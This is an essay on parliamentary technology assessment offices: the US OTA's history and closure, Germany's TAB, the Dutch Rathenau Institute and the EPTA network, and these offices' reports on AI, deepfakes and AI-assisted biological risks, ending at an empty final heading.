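# European parliamentary technology assessment offices as models for AI foresight in legislatures

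## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, made to inform decisions about it. Parliamentary technology assessment is the same work done for a legislature rather than a government or company. Foresight, a related practice, is the systematic study of several possible futures, whereas a forecast describes only one. Several European parliaments have offices for such studies, modelled on the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress authorised in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. Supporters of reviving the OTA now say Congress needs such an office for subjects including artificial intelligence (AI).

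The term "technology assessment" dates from October 1966, when a House science subcommittee used it in a report on the side effects of technical innovation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Document of the Day* (2009). Members of Congress were already complaining that they had to judge technical programmes on other people's word. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service, the research agency that serves Congress, records several of these complaints. In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, told a hearing that members had "to take a great deal on faith". That August, Senator Edward Bartlett said that the experts who testified for a programme were far too often the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money if Congress approved it. In the House debate of 1972, Representative Chuck Mosher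 described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

These members were worried mainly about the president's agencies, but their reasoning also applies to companies, since a firm that sells a technology usually knows most about it and has a stake in the law. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that members must suspect an undisclosed agenda behind any report from outside. Some critics in 1972 said that existing congressional staff could do the job for less money than a new agency, and that objection came back in 1995.

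### How OTA worked

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) one basic function, to "provide early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. A thirteen-member Technology Assessment Board controlled the office. It consisted of six senators and six representatives, each group split evenly between the majority and minority parties, and OTA's director, who had no vote. The chair alternated between the two chambers with each new Congress. The Board set policy, appointed the director for six years and could dismiss the director sooner. An advisory council reviewed OTA's work when the Board asked it to. The council had ten outside members, plus the heads of the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (the congressional auditor, now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO).

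Only a committee chair, the Board, or the director in consultation with the Board could start a study. A committee's senior minority member had to go through the chair. OTA's staff then recruited an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties, hired contractors for parts of the research, held workshops and sent the draft out for review. Executive agencies had to supply information on request. The Board then approved the report's release, though OTA noted in the front matter that the Board did not necessarily share the report's views.

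OTA gave legislators a set of policy options, meaning possible measures and their effects, usually without recommending any of them. Its first report, on generic drugs in 1974, had made explicit recommendations. *Identity Shaping* (Hahn, Merz and Scherz, 2015) attributes the change to the Act's voting rule, which required a majority of the Board for any recommendation. The Board's twelve votes were split evenly by party, so a majority of seven needed at least one member from each side, and a list of options was easier to agree on than a choice among them. Options probably also suited legislators. Peha thought they often do not want to be told what to do, but want the pros and cons of each course so that they can decide for themselves.

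OTA was a small agency. The Congressional Research Service gives its budget as $2 million in fiscal year 1974 and $21.3 million in 1995, its highest before adjusting for inflation; in real terms, the peak came in 1992. Congress capped the staff at 143 employees from 1985. Budget documents from the early 1990s show totals of around 200, but these may include contractors, on whom OTA relied heavily. The office produced about 750 publications, including background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, according to participants in a 2018 Georgetown University workshop.

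### One report, from request to law

OTA's study of electronic surveillance is a good case for following these steps because the committee papers from before and after it survive. In the early 1980s, US wiretap law still rested on a 1968 statute that protected little beyond voice calls on a telephone company's wires. It did not cover email or data traffic between computers, and it was unclear whether it covered mobile phones. Representative Robert Kastenmeier, who chaired the House Judiciary subcommittee on courts and civil liberties, asked OTA to study the problem, as did the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs.

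OTA studied the question as part of a larger assessment of federal information technology. The assessment's twenty-member advisory panel, chaired by the Cornell political scientist Theodore Lowi, included people from industry, universities, the American Civil Liberties Union, a public library and a state finance office. A workshop brought FBI and customs officials together with private attorneys, a magistrate and civil libertarians. Staff also sent a questionnaire to federal agencies, and 35 of the 142 units that replied said they used or planned to use surveillance technologies. The Justice Department, AT&T and the Electronic Mail Association supplied reviewers.

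The Office of Technology Assessment's 72-page report *Federal Government Information Technology: Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985) identified five stages at which someone could intercept an email, from the sender's terminal to the copies the email company kept. It found little or no legal protection at most of them. Congress could do nothing and leave the matter to the courts. It could also extend the wiretap statute to data, email and every kind of telephone call, set up a board to oversee the government's use of databases for surveillance, or amend the computer crime law. The report recommended none of these options, but it said that doing nothing would lead to "continued uncertainty and confusion".

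Kastenmeier released the study at a hearing on 24 October 1985, two years after asking for it, and called it "an expert, nonpartisan examination". The transcript is in the House Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (1986). Fred Weingarten, who managed OTA's communications programme, testified next, most usefully on drafting. Weingarten said that writing separate legal definitions for a phone call, an electronic mail message and an electronic funds transfer would be "like trying to write with ink on flowing water", because the services were changing so fast that the definitions would fail almost before Congress had printed them. Weingarten added that a comprehensive approach, such as the bill before the subcommittee, might be the only technologically feasible one, which came close to an endorsement even though OTA avoided recommendations.

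It is harder to say how much the study changed. Kastenmeier in the House and Patrick Leahy in the Senate had already introduced identical bills on 19 September, five weeks before its release. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) traces the legislation to a letter that Leahy sent to the attorney general in 1984, but the same history cites OTA's conclusion that legal protections for email were "weak, ambiguous, or non-existent". Congress also adopted only some of OTA's options. The House text of 23 June 1986, in the *Congressional Record* (1986), covered email and data but left out the radio part of a cordless telephone call, although one of OTA's options was to treat all calls alike. According to the dates reprinted with the Senate committee's report, final passage came in the first two days of October 1986, about three years after Kastenmeier's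 request.

So OTA supplied evidence and a drafting principle for a bill that others had begun. Most of its reports had less demonstrable influence. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, written just after the closure, claims a clear and identifiable impact on Congress only "occasionally".

### The closure

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 on the "Contract with America", a platform that promised a smaller federal budget and fast results. The House never formally appointed its members of OTA's Board for the new Congress, so the senators governed the agency alone. In 1995 the House Appropriations Committee proposed ending OTA's funding. Ron Packard, who chaired its subcommittee on the legislative branch, called this "legislative rightsizing".

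Some Republicans tried to save the office. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its money and analysts into the Congressional Research Service. Henry Hyde told the House that the plan would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million without losing the function. Accounts of the outcome conflict. The Congressional Research Service writes that the transfer did not pass, but it quotes a Senate Appropriations Committee report stating that the House had adopted one. The Senate committee opposed a merger, arguing that it would substantially harm the research service. The spending law of 19 November 1995, reproduced in a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*, set the terms for closing OTA. Congress did not repeal the 1972 Act, however, so it could in principle reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new Board.

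The saving was trivial next to the federal budget, so money alone does not explain the closure. In The Washington Spectator's *The Quiet Defunding of the OTA*, Vic Fazio, a Democrat who tried to restore the funding, recalled OTA as "a symbolically important entity to get rid of" and named the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, as the chief advocate of closing it. The political scientist Bruce Bimber (1998) argued in *The Death of an Agency* that Congress targeted OTA because it had a tiny budget, low visibility and no constituency. In the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, Robert Filner, then a Democratic congressman, similarly said that it "didn't have much political support". Hahn and colleagues think the reasons are not fully clear. Bimber's account fits the facts best, because it explains why Congress closed OTA but kept its larger sister agencies.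 OTA took no side on policy, which gave nobody a strong reason to defend it.

### The charges and the replies

Of the three main complaints against OTA, slowness has the most support. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often "came well after the decisions had been made", and even OTA's supporters made the same criticism. Defenders reply that staff also testified, briefed committees and wrote shorter papers. After a report on network security in September 1994, for instance, OTA prepared a background paper for the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. Representative Rush Holt added in 2006 that many of the old reports were still useful. Both replies are fair, but neither fully answers Walker. A briefing halfway through a study comes before the outside review that gave OTA's reports their authority, and a report that stays useful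 for years still doesn't help a committee that has already voted. The surveillance study took two years but arrived in time, mainly because the bill took longer. It is unclear how often reports came too late, because none of the critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service gives a count.

Packard argued for closing the office on the grounds that it duplicated other bodies' work. He said the Congressional Research Service had a science division, the General Accounting Office had scientific staff, and the National Academy of Sciences or private contractors could do the rest. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that the accounting office employed "auditors and accountants, not scientists", that the research service was busy with members' requests, and that all these agencies faced budget cuts or extra duties. Peha later added that the National Academies generally try to bring experts to a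 consensus on what Congress should do, rather than offer a set of options.

Events after 1995 favour OTA's defenders on the charge of duplication. Congress's use of the National Academies rose at first but soon fell back to its earlier level. GAO published its first technology assessment only in November 2002 and had completed 16 by April 2020, a year after it set up a dedicated team for the work. If other bodies had been doing the same work as OTA, more of it should have continued after OTA closed. Congress may simply have wanted less of it, but that is a different complaint from duplication.

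Critics accused OTA of partisan bias from early on, mainly over a few subjects. Donald Lambro, a Washington reporter, wrote in 1980 that OTA's studies followed the concerns and opinions of Senator Ted Kennedy. The most bitter dispute was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. OTA's director, John Gibbons, had three analysts review the disputed study. They commended it, but Heritage called the reviewers unsympathetic to strategic defence. Holt defended OTA by arguing that the technology would not work as claimed and that OTA had reported this.

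There is also good evidence against a general partisan slant at OTA. Heritage itself found OTA's quality controls generally as careful as those of its sister agencies. In 1991 a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two think tanks of different political leanings, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), which quotes this finding, adds that the project attributed much of this credibility to OTA's avoidance of firm stands. Packard, while arguing for closure, conceded that OTA had "done a good job".

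A narrower version of the complaint holds up better. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so they also held the House committee chairs that could request studies. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Woodrow Wilson Center, argued that framing any technology assessment involves value judgements, however careful the analysis that follows. A minority party could therefore distrust the choice of questions even if it could not fault the answers. In 2004, nine years after OTA closed, *Science and Congress* in The New Atlantis named the belief that OTA had been biased as the most significant reason Republicans opposed its return.

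Anyone designing a successor had to decide who controls the agenda and who can cut the funding. The 1972 Act let the Board, which was evenly split between the parties, order studies itself. This gave the minority some influence, but the easiest way to get a study was through a committee chair, who came from the majority party. Congress authorised up to $5 million for OTA's first two years and "such sums as may be necessary" after that, so the office depended on an annual appropriation. The Board's even split did not protect this funding, because a majority in each chamber set the appropriation, and in 1995 those majorities provided only enough money to close the office.

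## How European parliaments built their own offices, from the 1980s to 2026

Several European parliaments set up offices modelled on OTA in the 1980s, for much the same reason as Congress. In France, after debates on nuclear, space and cable programmes, members concluded that they needed their own assessment body to judge the government's plans. Armin Grunwald's *Science Advice to Parliaments* (2026) lists Denmark, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands among the other early cases. Grunwald heads the German office, so he writes about it as an insider.

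Germany took longer. In April 1973 the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, proposed a technology assessment office for the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. According to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*, sixteen years of further proposals and two study commissions followed. In May 1989 the second commission presented three rival designs. The Greens wanted a foundation with its own institute, overseen by members of parliament and outside experts. The Social Democrats wanted about 15 scientists inside the Bundestag. The governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats preferred to hire an outside research institution and have the Bundestag's research committee direct it.

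The research committee recommended the coalition's design in October 1989. It argued that hearings, study commissions and the Bundestag's research service had proved valuable, but that parliament needed permanent advice because technology was changing faster. The coalition's majority passed the plan on 16 November.

### An office under contract

Section 56a of the Bundestag's rules of procedure makes the research committee responsible for commissioning technology assessments and allows it to use a scientific institution outside the parliamentary administration. On 29 August 1990 the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre signed a contract for a three-year pilot phase and set up the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB). The Bundestag made the arrangement permanent in March 1993 and has since awarded the work for five years at a time. The nuclear centre is now part of the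 Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), whose institute for technology assessment still runs TAB. The current contract ends on 31 August 2028.

The Bundestag (2025) gives three reasons in its data handbook for keeping TAB outside its administration: Germany already had experts in the field, a contractor would be more flexible, and political parties would find it harder to interfere. Under the contract, TAB's head takes no instructions from the contractor, KIT, on the content of the work, so KIT cannot use the office to lobby for itself.

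Grunwald credits the regular tenders with making TAB adaptable, though they have changed only the operator's partners, never the operator. The current partners are a Berlin institute for futures studies and VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik, a company that does the horizon scanning. According to KIT's *Technology Assessment* (2023), the committee decided unanimously in 2023 to keep KIT. A five-year contract probably gives TAB more security than OTA had with its yearly appropriation, at least between tenders.

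TAB is much smaller than OTA was. According to the science news service idw, TAB's annual budget is about €2.6 million, including payments to the partners and for outside reports. An earlier idw notice shows that the Bundestag had raised the budget to that level by 2018, so inflation will have reduced its real value unless the budget has increased since. TAB employed eight scientists in 2012, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a directory from the network of European offices. TAB can cover a wide range of subjects only because it buys much of its research from outside.

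### How a topic becomes a study

The research committee has a standing rapporteurs' group for technology assessment, with one member from each parliamentary group. The rapporteurs prepare every decision about TAB, from the choice of topics to the approval of finished reports, and they decide by consensus. Consensus is unusual in a parliament where the governing parties hold the majority on every committee. Grunwald explains that under majority rule those parties could suppress any topic the opposition wanted.

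The German opposition therefore has more say over topics than the minority party had at OTA. But consensus also gives every group, including the governing parties, a veto, and a topic that embarrasses any of these groups may never become a study. According to EPTA, the full committee had a looser rule in 2012, under which a proposal passed unless a third of the members opposed it.

The 2026/27 work programme, for example, began with a consultation that the committee's chair, Karl Lauterbach, opened in spring 2026. The parliamentary groups and specialist committees sent in about 50 proposals. TAB drew up project plans, the rapporteurs made a preliminary selection, and the committee adopted the programme on 24 June. It contains three full projects and nine short studies, on subjects including antibiotic resistance, geothermal energy and AI agents. Six more proposals will become topic briefs,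 so about a third of the 50 will lead to a publication.

TAB then began preparing calls for tenders for outside expert reports. The first projects were due to start later in 2026, with the others following until the end of 2027. A committee that proposed a topic in the spring may wait more than a year and a half for the result. A subject that comes up just after a round closes would normally have to wait for the next one, which adds to the delay. Grunwald gives the usual interval between rounds as about 18 months, but the previous round ended in July 2024, almost two years before this one.

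Grunwald defends parliament's control of the agenda, arguing that deciding which questions are urgent is a political act and that this control keeps TAB from studying subjects that hardly interest the Bundestag. But members may not yet have heard of the technology they most need to know about. TAB deals with this partly through horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of developments that may later need a full study.

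### What TAB produces

In its early years TAB mostly wrote reports of several hundred pages. Over the past decade it has added shorter formats, because members wanted information sooner. In its activity report for 2024 and 2025, TAB (2026) lists the following output:

| Product | Content | Completed in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full project | In-depth study of a technology and its effects, with policy options | 8 |
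| TA-Kompakt study | Quicker study with less breadth and depth | 6 |
| Topic brief | About ten pages on an emerging development, from horizon scanning | 18 |
| Foresight report | Trends and risks in one infrastructure system | 6 |
| Resilience dossier | Weak points, scenarios to 2050 and options for one part of such a system | 1 |

For a full project, TAB commissions reports from specialists, evaluates them and combines the results into a single report for the Bundestag. It often holds workshops with members and outside experts during the project. The research committee then approves the report, which means only that TAB has done what the committee asked for. Any political debate about the findings comes afterwards. Most full reports have a four-page summary in German and English.

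The TA-Kompakt series began in January 2025 with a study of nuclear fusion. The foresight reports come from the Resilience Radar, a programme TAB started in 2023 after the pandemic and Russia's attack on Ukraine had made security of supply a political issue. Each cycle covers three systems. The first covers energy, food and transport, and the second covers education and research, health, and water. The rapporteurs pick one problem from these reports for closer study, such as water management in farming, on which TAB published a dossier in autumn 2025. They have already approved the list of systems up to 2028, so the programme is unlikely to pick up unexpected developments in other fields.

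Like OTA, TAB sets out policy options and leaves the choice to politicians, but it does not keep strictly to this. In *Goodbye Expert-Based Policy Advice?* (2021), Kehl, Albrecht, Riousset and colleagues, who worked at TAB, examined 30 of its reports on digital subjects. They found that many of the options read like recommendations, with phrases such as "should be done". All 30 reports also appealed to values. Social goals such as access to digital services appeared in 18 reports, economic goals in 17, and basic rights, mainly privacy, in 14. The reports usually took these values from existing law or declared political aims, which made them hard to attack as partisan. It probably also helps that every parliamentary group has agreed to the question before TAB starts work.

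### The election of 2025

Germany's early election in February 2025 interrupted the part of TAB's work that depends on members. The rapporteurs had met nine times in 2024. After the election, the Bundestag needed a new research committee and a new rapporteurs' group. It formed the committee in May, and TAB introduced itself to the committee in early June, but the monthly meetings with rapporteurs resumed only in September. The new group dealt first with the latest foresight reports, then with several finished studies that were ready for approval. TAB held no large events in the Bundestag that year.

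Research continued because TAB's contract does not end with the parliament, but a study finished on time can still wait months for members to deal with it. Ordinary elections also slow TAB down. Grunwald estimates that 60% to 80% of committee members are new after each one and usually know nothing about the office.

### The Rathenau Institute

The Dutch office began in the executive, when the minister of education and sciences founded the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment in 1986 on the advice of a commission led by the physicist Gerhart Rathenau. It took the name Rathenau Institute in 1994 and moved into the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. Its legal basis is a founding order published in the government gazette in 2009.

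The institute's task is to inform public debate and political judgement on science, technology and innovation, with a particular duty to support the Dutch parliament's two houses and the European Parliament. It does its own research and organises public dialogues, for instance on the digital society. TAB had no such public role at first, because German politicians did not want one. They have since changed their minds, and TAB now does more for the public, but the Bundestag is still its only client.

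The Rathenau Institute publishes two-year work programmes and also takes requests in between, without a selection round like the Bundestag's. The institute explains in a leaflet for new members of the lower house's digital affairs committee that a parliamentary committee can ask for research directly, without going through a ministry or passing a motion. The social affairs committee obtained a study of work this way in 2020. From 2020 to 2022, the institute also supported the upper house in a longer inquiry into the government's use of algorithms.

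Before a debate in one of its fields, the institute sends members a short "message to parliament". It also takes part in round tables and technical briefings, and will present its findings to a single parliamentary group or talk to an individual member. Because the messages follow the parliamentary calendar, this arrangement is a better answer than TAB's to the old complaint that OTA's reports arrived after the vote. However, the messages can only draw on research the institute has already done.

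Ministries also request studies from the institute. In 2021 it reported on harmful behaviour online for the justice ministry's research centre. In 2022 it published a study for the interior ministry on how government agencies protect human rights when they use computer systems to profile people. Such requests probably get the findings to officials who can act on them, but they also bring the institute closer to the executive than OTA's founders would have wanted.

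Grunwald describes the Rathenau Institute's tie to politics as "rather loose" and places the French office at the other extreme, because deputies and senators lead it. TAB lies between the two. Members of parliament choose what it studies but have no say in its findings, and at least one parliamentary group or committee has requested each study. The Rathenau Institute can respond faster and speak more freely, but it is less sure that anyone in parliament is waiting for its work.

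### The EPTA network

The offices belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which dates from 1990. According to EPTA's *Organisational rules*, a full member must operate in Europe, work on technology assessment or something close to it, serve a parliament, have its own budget and secretariat, and be competent in science and technology. EPTA's *Full Members* lists 14 offices, which serve twelve countries, Catalonia and the European Parliament. EPTA's *Associates* lists another ten bodies, including the US Government Accountability Office and offices in Japan, Korea and Chile. Associates take part in all EPTA activities, but they have no vote on the EPTA Council, which consists of members of parliament and representatives of the offices' advisory boards.

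The EPTA presidency changes every year, and the office that holds it hosts the annual conference. EPTA reports that Greece passed the presidency to Luxembourg in Athens on 2 November 2026, at a meeting on urban transport. Most years EPTA also publishes a joint report, largely made up of chapters by the national offices. The 2025 edition, on energy, had 20 chapters by national offices, and the 2024 edition dealt with AI and democracy. Staff from the offices also meet in person once a year and online every month. In 2024 they compared their report formats, and in 2025 they discussed using AI tools in their own research.

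EPTA has no authority over what its members study or publish. Its Council decides on cooperation and on who may join. Three or more members can start a common project if they leave it open to the rest, but they alone are responsible for the results. The network also has little money to offer, since its members pay for its meetings, projects and website. It can spread a method or a finding between parliaments, but it cannot make an office take up an urgent subject, or divide the work between offices studying the same thing.

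### Evidence of influence

It is difficult to show that any of these offices has changed a law. TAB's entry in EPTA's directory says that bills never name the sources that inspired them, and that technology assessment is only one of many inputs. It suggests looking instead at how satisfied members are, how often parliament discusses the reports, and how many studies members request.

The best figures are for committee discussions. The Bundestag records how often each committee took the lead on a TAB report and how often it advised another committee. Added together, these figures give 24 reports with a lead committee from 2010 to 2016 and 13 from 2017 to March 2022, or about three a year. On average, around five other committees also discussed each report. The list for the earlier period has 22 committees, including defence, sport and tourism, so the reports reach members beyond the research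 committee. In 2023, according to TAB, Bundestag papers mentioned its work 12 times, the full house debated two of its reports, and TAB presented results to committees six times. These counts show that members received the reports, but not that the reports changed any votes.

Members made nearly 70 proposals for 12 places in a round in about 2012, and about 50 for 12 places in 2026. This demand also suggests that they find the studies of some use, though making a proposal takes very little effort.

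Grunwald gives a few examples of direct influence. After TAB's study of nanotechnology, the Bundestag called on the government in 2003 to fund research into the health risks of nanomaterials. A study of a long power cut, which warned of numerous deaths within days, led to a review of civil protection. Christian Democrats sent the European Parliament a third study, on changing the clocks twice a year, and in 2019 the Parliament voted to end the practice, subject to agreement among the member states. The nanotechnology case is the most convincing, because the Bundestag itself acted on the subject of the report. Changing the clocks had many other opponents, so TAB's influence on the European vote is hard to judge. Grunwald says that most studies work less directly, by helping parties form a position on a technology that is new to them.

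Download and media figures are even less informative about legislators. TAB's website had more than 75,000 visitors in 2025, up from about 50,000 the year before, and over 100 articles in newspapers and specialist media mentioned TAB in 2024 and 2025. Just 25 publications accounted for about half of all downloads. These figures do not distinguish members of the Bundestag from other readers, such as students, and TAB cautions that the data cannot show how closely people engage with what they download. Grunwald considers TAB's public visibility "rather low" and suspects that balanced reports attract less coverage than polarising ones.

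### Closures in Europe

Like OTA, the Danish Board of Technology, one of the first such offices in Europe, lost its state funding. This happened in the early 2010s, and the board carried on as a private foundation. Denmark is now only an associate in EPTA. The Flemish Parliament in Belgium closed its institute at about the same time, and Flanders is on neither of EPTA's lists. Grunwald calls such offices "fragile and vulnerable in principle" and says the rise of populist parties has harmed parliamentary technology assessment in some European countries, though not yet in Germany.

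TAB's legal position does not rule out the same fate. Section 56a allows the Bundestag to hire an outside institution but does not oblige it to. The Bundestag could end TAB's work without repealing anything, by letting the contract run out in August 2028.

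## What the European offices have told parliaments about AI, 2023 to 2026

The European offices were studying AI well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. TAB's *Digital society and economy* web page lists studies of social bots from 2017, autonomous weapons from 2020 and algorithms in digital media from 2022. After ChatGPT's release, members of parliament wanted answers much sooner than a normal study could give them.

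### The response to ChatGPT

The Bundestag's research committee commissioned a study of ChatGPT's impact on 10 February 2023 (TAB, *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*). On 21 April, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023) explained how language models work, what people might use them for and what effects they might have. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. The committee debated the paper in public with outside experts on 26 April (TAB, *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag*, 2024). The abstract in EPTA's *ChatGPT and other computational models of language processing* describes a system that writes fluent answers, essays and computer programs, so TAB was assessing a tool that produces text and leaves the user to act on it.

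Ten weeks is very fast for technology assessment. TAB managed it because it wrote a background paper instead of running a full project and had followed research on language processing for some time. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Technology Assessment (ÖAW-ITA), which advises the Austrian parliament, likewise concluded from 2023 that an office can react quickly to a new product if it has already worked on something similar.

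That remark comes from the Austrian chapter of EPTA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence. Opportunities, Risks and Policy Challenges* (2023). The Catalan office held the network's presidency that year and initiated the report, which has fifteen chapters by individual offices and a joint summary on democracy, health, education and work. The offices also asked members of their parliaments six questions. In Austria only two of a possible five members answered in time, because the questionnaire went out just before the summer recess.

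EPTA's main worries were disinformation, bias and the power of the few companies that could afford to build such models. It predicted neither mass unemployment nor a boom in jobs. It called for regulation of both the development and the use of AI, and for training for workers and teachers. It also discussed language models built nationally, but left open who would build and run them. Several offices admitted that speed was a problem for them too. The Austrians wrote that technology assessment sometimes "has to be even faster than before", and TAB thought established procedures needed to be tested.

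The Dutch interior ministry, meanwhile, had asked the Rathenau Institute for a quick overview. The institute reviewed the literature, held workshops and interviewed experts, and published the result in Dutch in December 2023 and in English the following March. Rathenau Instituut's *Generative AI* groups the risks under safety, effects on human development, and the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, with damage to democracy running through all three. The institute concluded that existing and planned policies might not be enough. It gave the government five courses of action:

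- make it possible to take harmful applications off the market
- make sure that legal frameworks are future-proof
- invest in international AI policy
- set an ambitious agenda for socially responsible generative AI
- encourage public debate on whether the technology is desirable

These are closer to recommendations than to OTA's neutral options, though the institute examined their difficulties. On the first, it doubted that the EU's planned AI Act would work as intended. Product safety law normally relies on measurable limits, such as those on smartphone radiation, but nobody had defined an "acceptable" level of discrimination. The institute also expected the large number of AI providers to strain the supervisory authorities.

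Parts of both texts are now out of date. EPTA wrote that language models lacked a search engine's connection to its sources, but only two months later Rathenau Instituut described models linked to search engines. EPTA also said these systems had "very shallow reasoning capabilities", but by late 2026 they were proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The AI Act, still under negotiation when the institute was writing, has since become law. The passages on who owns the models and how little outsiders can check are less dated. Assessments that rely on what a model cannot yet do go out of date much faster than those about ownership or law.

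### Democracy and deepfakes

The Norwegian Board of Technology chose AI and democracy as the joint topic for 2024. In EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), 19 offices, including those of the United States and Japan, each covered the same three subjects: AI in campaigns and public debate, AI in parliaments and public services, and democratic control of AI. The Norwegian editors combined the answers into a summary and presented it in Oslo on 21 October 2024, at a conference with representatives of 27 parliaments.

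The offices had seen no systematic use of AI to influence elections and no lasting effect on any election. They warned against concluding that the fears had been exaggerated, because much of the material circulates in closed groups where it is hard to measure. They had seen individual cases, such as a fake video posted by the Danish People's Party in April 2024, in which the prime minister announced that Christmas and Easter would no longer be public holidays. Seven Danish parties have since adopted a voluntary policy against making such videos of politicians without the politicians' consent.

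The summary gives examples of what countries had done rather than a single list of options. They include a French law requiring parties to disclose their use of AI, a Swedish agency against foreign disinformation, and computers and language models under national control. This is useful to a member who wants to know what has been tried elsewhere, but EPTA offers little evidence on which measures worked, because most were too new. The report also came out just before agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer for their users, became widely available.

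Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people, show how differently the offices time their work. ÖAW-ITA briefed the Austrian parliament about them in 2018. Parliament then asked for an action plan, and a working party led by the interior ministry delivered one in 2022. Most offices cannot show such a clear link between an early warning and a government document, though this one took four years. TAB's report on deepfakes, published on 2 March 2026, gives an overview of the technology, its social effects and the legal problems, and sets out options for politicians, companies and civil society. By then the Spanish government had approved a draft law against deepfakes, in June 2024, and the AI Act contained a duty to label AI-generated content. The report therefore came too late to serve as an early warning, but its legal analysis could still help members decide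 whether German law needed changing.

### AI and biological weapons

TAB's most substantial recent work on AI is its report no. 217, *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz*, which the Bundestag printed in 2026. The Defence Committee proposed the study, and the research committee then commissioned TAB to analyse the security risks of combining AI with biotechnology and to describe existing controls and ways to improve them. TAB reviewed the literature and commissioned two expert reports, one on regulation and one on the knowledge needed for a weapons project. Roman Wölfel, the head of the German armed forces' microbiology institute, read a draft.

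The report examines three concerns. AI might make it easier for people without expertise, or for groups not backed by a state, to produce dangerous biological agents. It might make more dangerous or entirely new agents possible. And it might weaken the measures meant to prevent or contain an attack.

On the first concern, TAB distinguished between kinds of evidence that people often confuse in public debate. In written tests of relevant knowledge, several language models match or exceed human experts. TAB doubted that these tests measure practical skill, much of which people learn only by working in a laboratory. Studies comparing people who have access to a language model with people who have only ordinary internet tools have produced conflicting results. Several larger studies found no statistically significant benefit, but a recent one found that students with little or no background in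 biology did much better when they used several models together, sometimes reaching or passing expert level. Outsiders can hardly check such results, because the researchers usually withhold the tasks and raw data for security reasons.

The most direct evidence comes from the first large trial of its kind in a real laboratory. TAB's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, an English summary of the report, explains that in the trial, language models from mid-2025 helped students with little or no laboratory experience no more than conventional internet tools did. TAB concluded that AI is currently unlikely to lower the barriers substantially for people with little or no specialist knowledge. It left open what newer models would change and how much they might help someone with doctorate-level training in biology. The second question is probably more serious, because a trained person has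 fewer obstacles left to overcome.

TAB was similarly cautious about the other two concerns. It doubted that pathogens could be deliberately improved and considered the design of completely new ones out of reach for now, mainly because suitable data are lacking. It thought design software might help someone get around existing safety checks, but considered the size of that risk unclear. It expected large weapons programmes to remain mostly a matter for states, which do not need AI for them but could use it to speed up some steps.

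A week after the public hearing, the news service Table.Media ran a headline stating that the risk of secret production was constantly rising, a firmer claim than any in TAB's conclusions. TAB had considered the danger that its report might draw the attention of malicious readers, but decided that members of parliament could not judge the risk of secret production realistically without some detail.

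### Four fields of action and an "if-then" strategy

TAB considered the worst cases improbable. It still proposed precautions in four fields, because those cases would have extreme consequences and nobody can reliably predict how the technology will develop.

The first field is the step from a digital design to physical material. Germany could support the planned European Biotech Act, which would oblige suppliers of synthetic DNA to check that customers ordering risky sequences have a legitimate need for them. It could also require publicly funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. TAB cites an estimate by Zakaria and colleagues that each euro spent on compulsory screening would save the EU about six euros in losses. That ratio depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of a pandemic-scale event, which came largely from a survey of experts, so the estimate is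 better evidence that screening is cheap than that it would save any particular sum.

The second field is the AI systems themselves, where the state could consider controlling access to the most powerful biological design models or to the data needed to build them. TAB strongly warned that these restrictions could also delay medical research and the development of countermeasures. In the third field, Germany could help strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 member states but no binding way to verify that they comply. TAB suggested structured self-reporting and voluntary visits by other states, which it considered easier to agree on than surprise inspections. The fourth field is preparedness: earlier detection of outbreaks, faster vaccine production, and cooperation with AI companies to identify users who appear to be planning harm.

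The "if-then" strategy belongs to the second field, and TAB took it from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. A standing panel of experts would monitor the technology and regularly reassess its risks. Certain findings, such as a model crossing an agreed threshold, would trigger a new risk assessment and, where necessary, stricter measures. TAB adds that the measures could also be relaxed.

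This is a sensible answer to the speed problem, because parliament would decide in advance what should happen instead of waiting for another two-year study. Its value would depend on the thresholds, but TAB's summary doesn't include any. Somebody would also have to run it. TAB's project has ended, so the monitoring that TAB considers essential requires either the new panel or another mandate from the Bundestag.

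### What the delay cost

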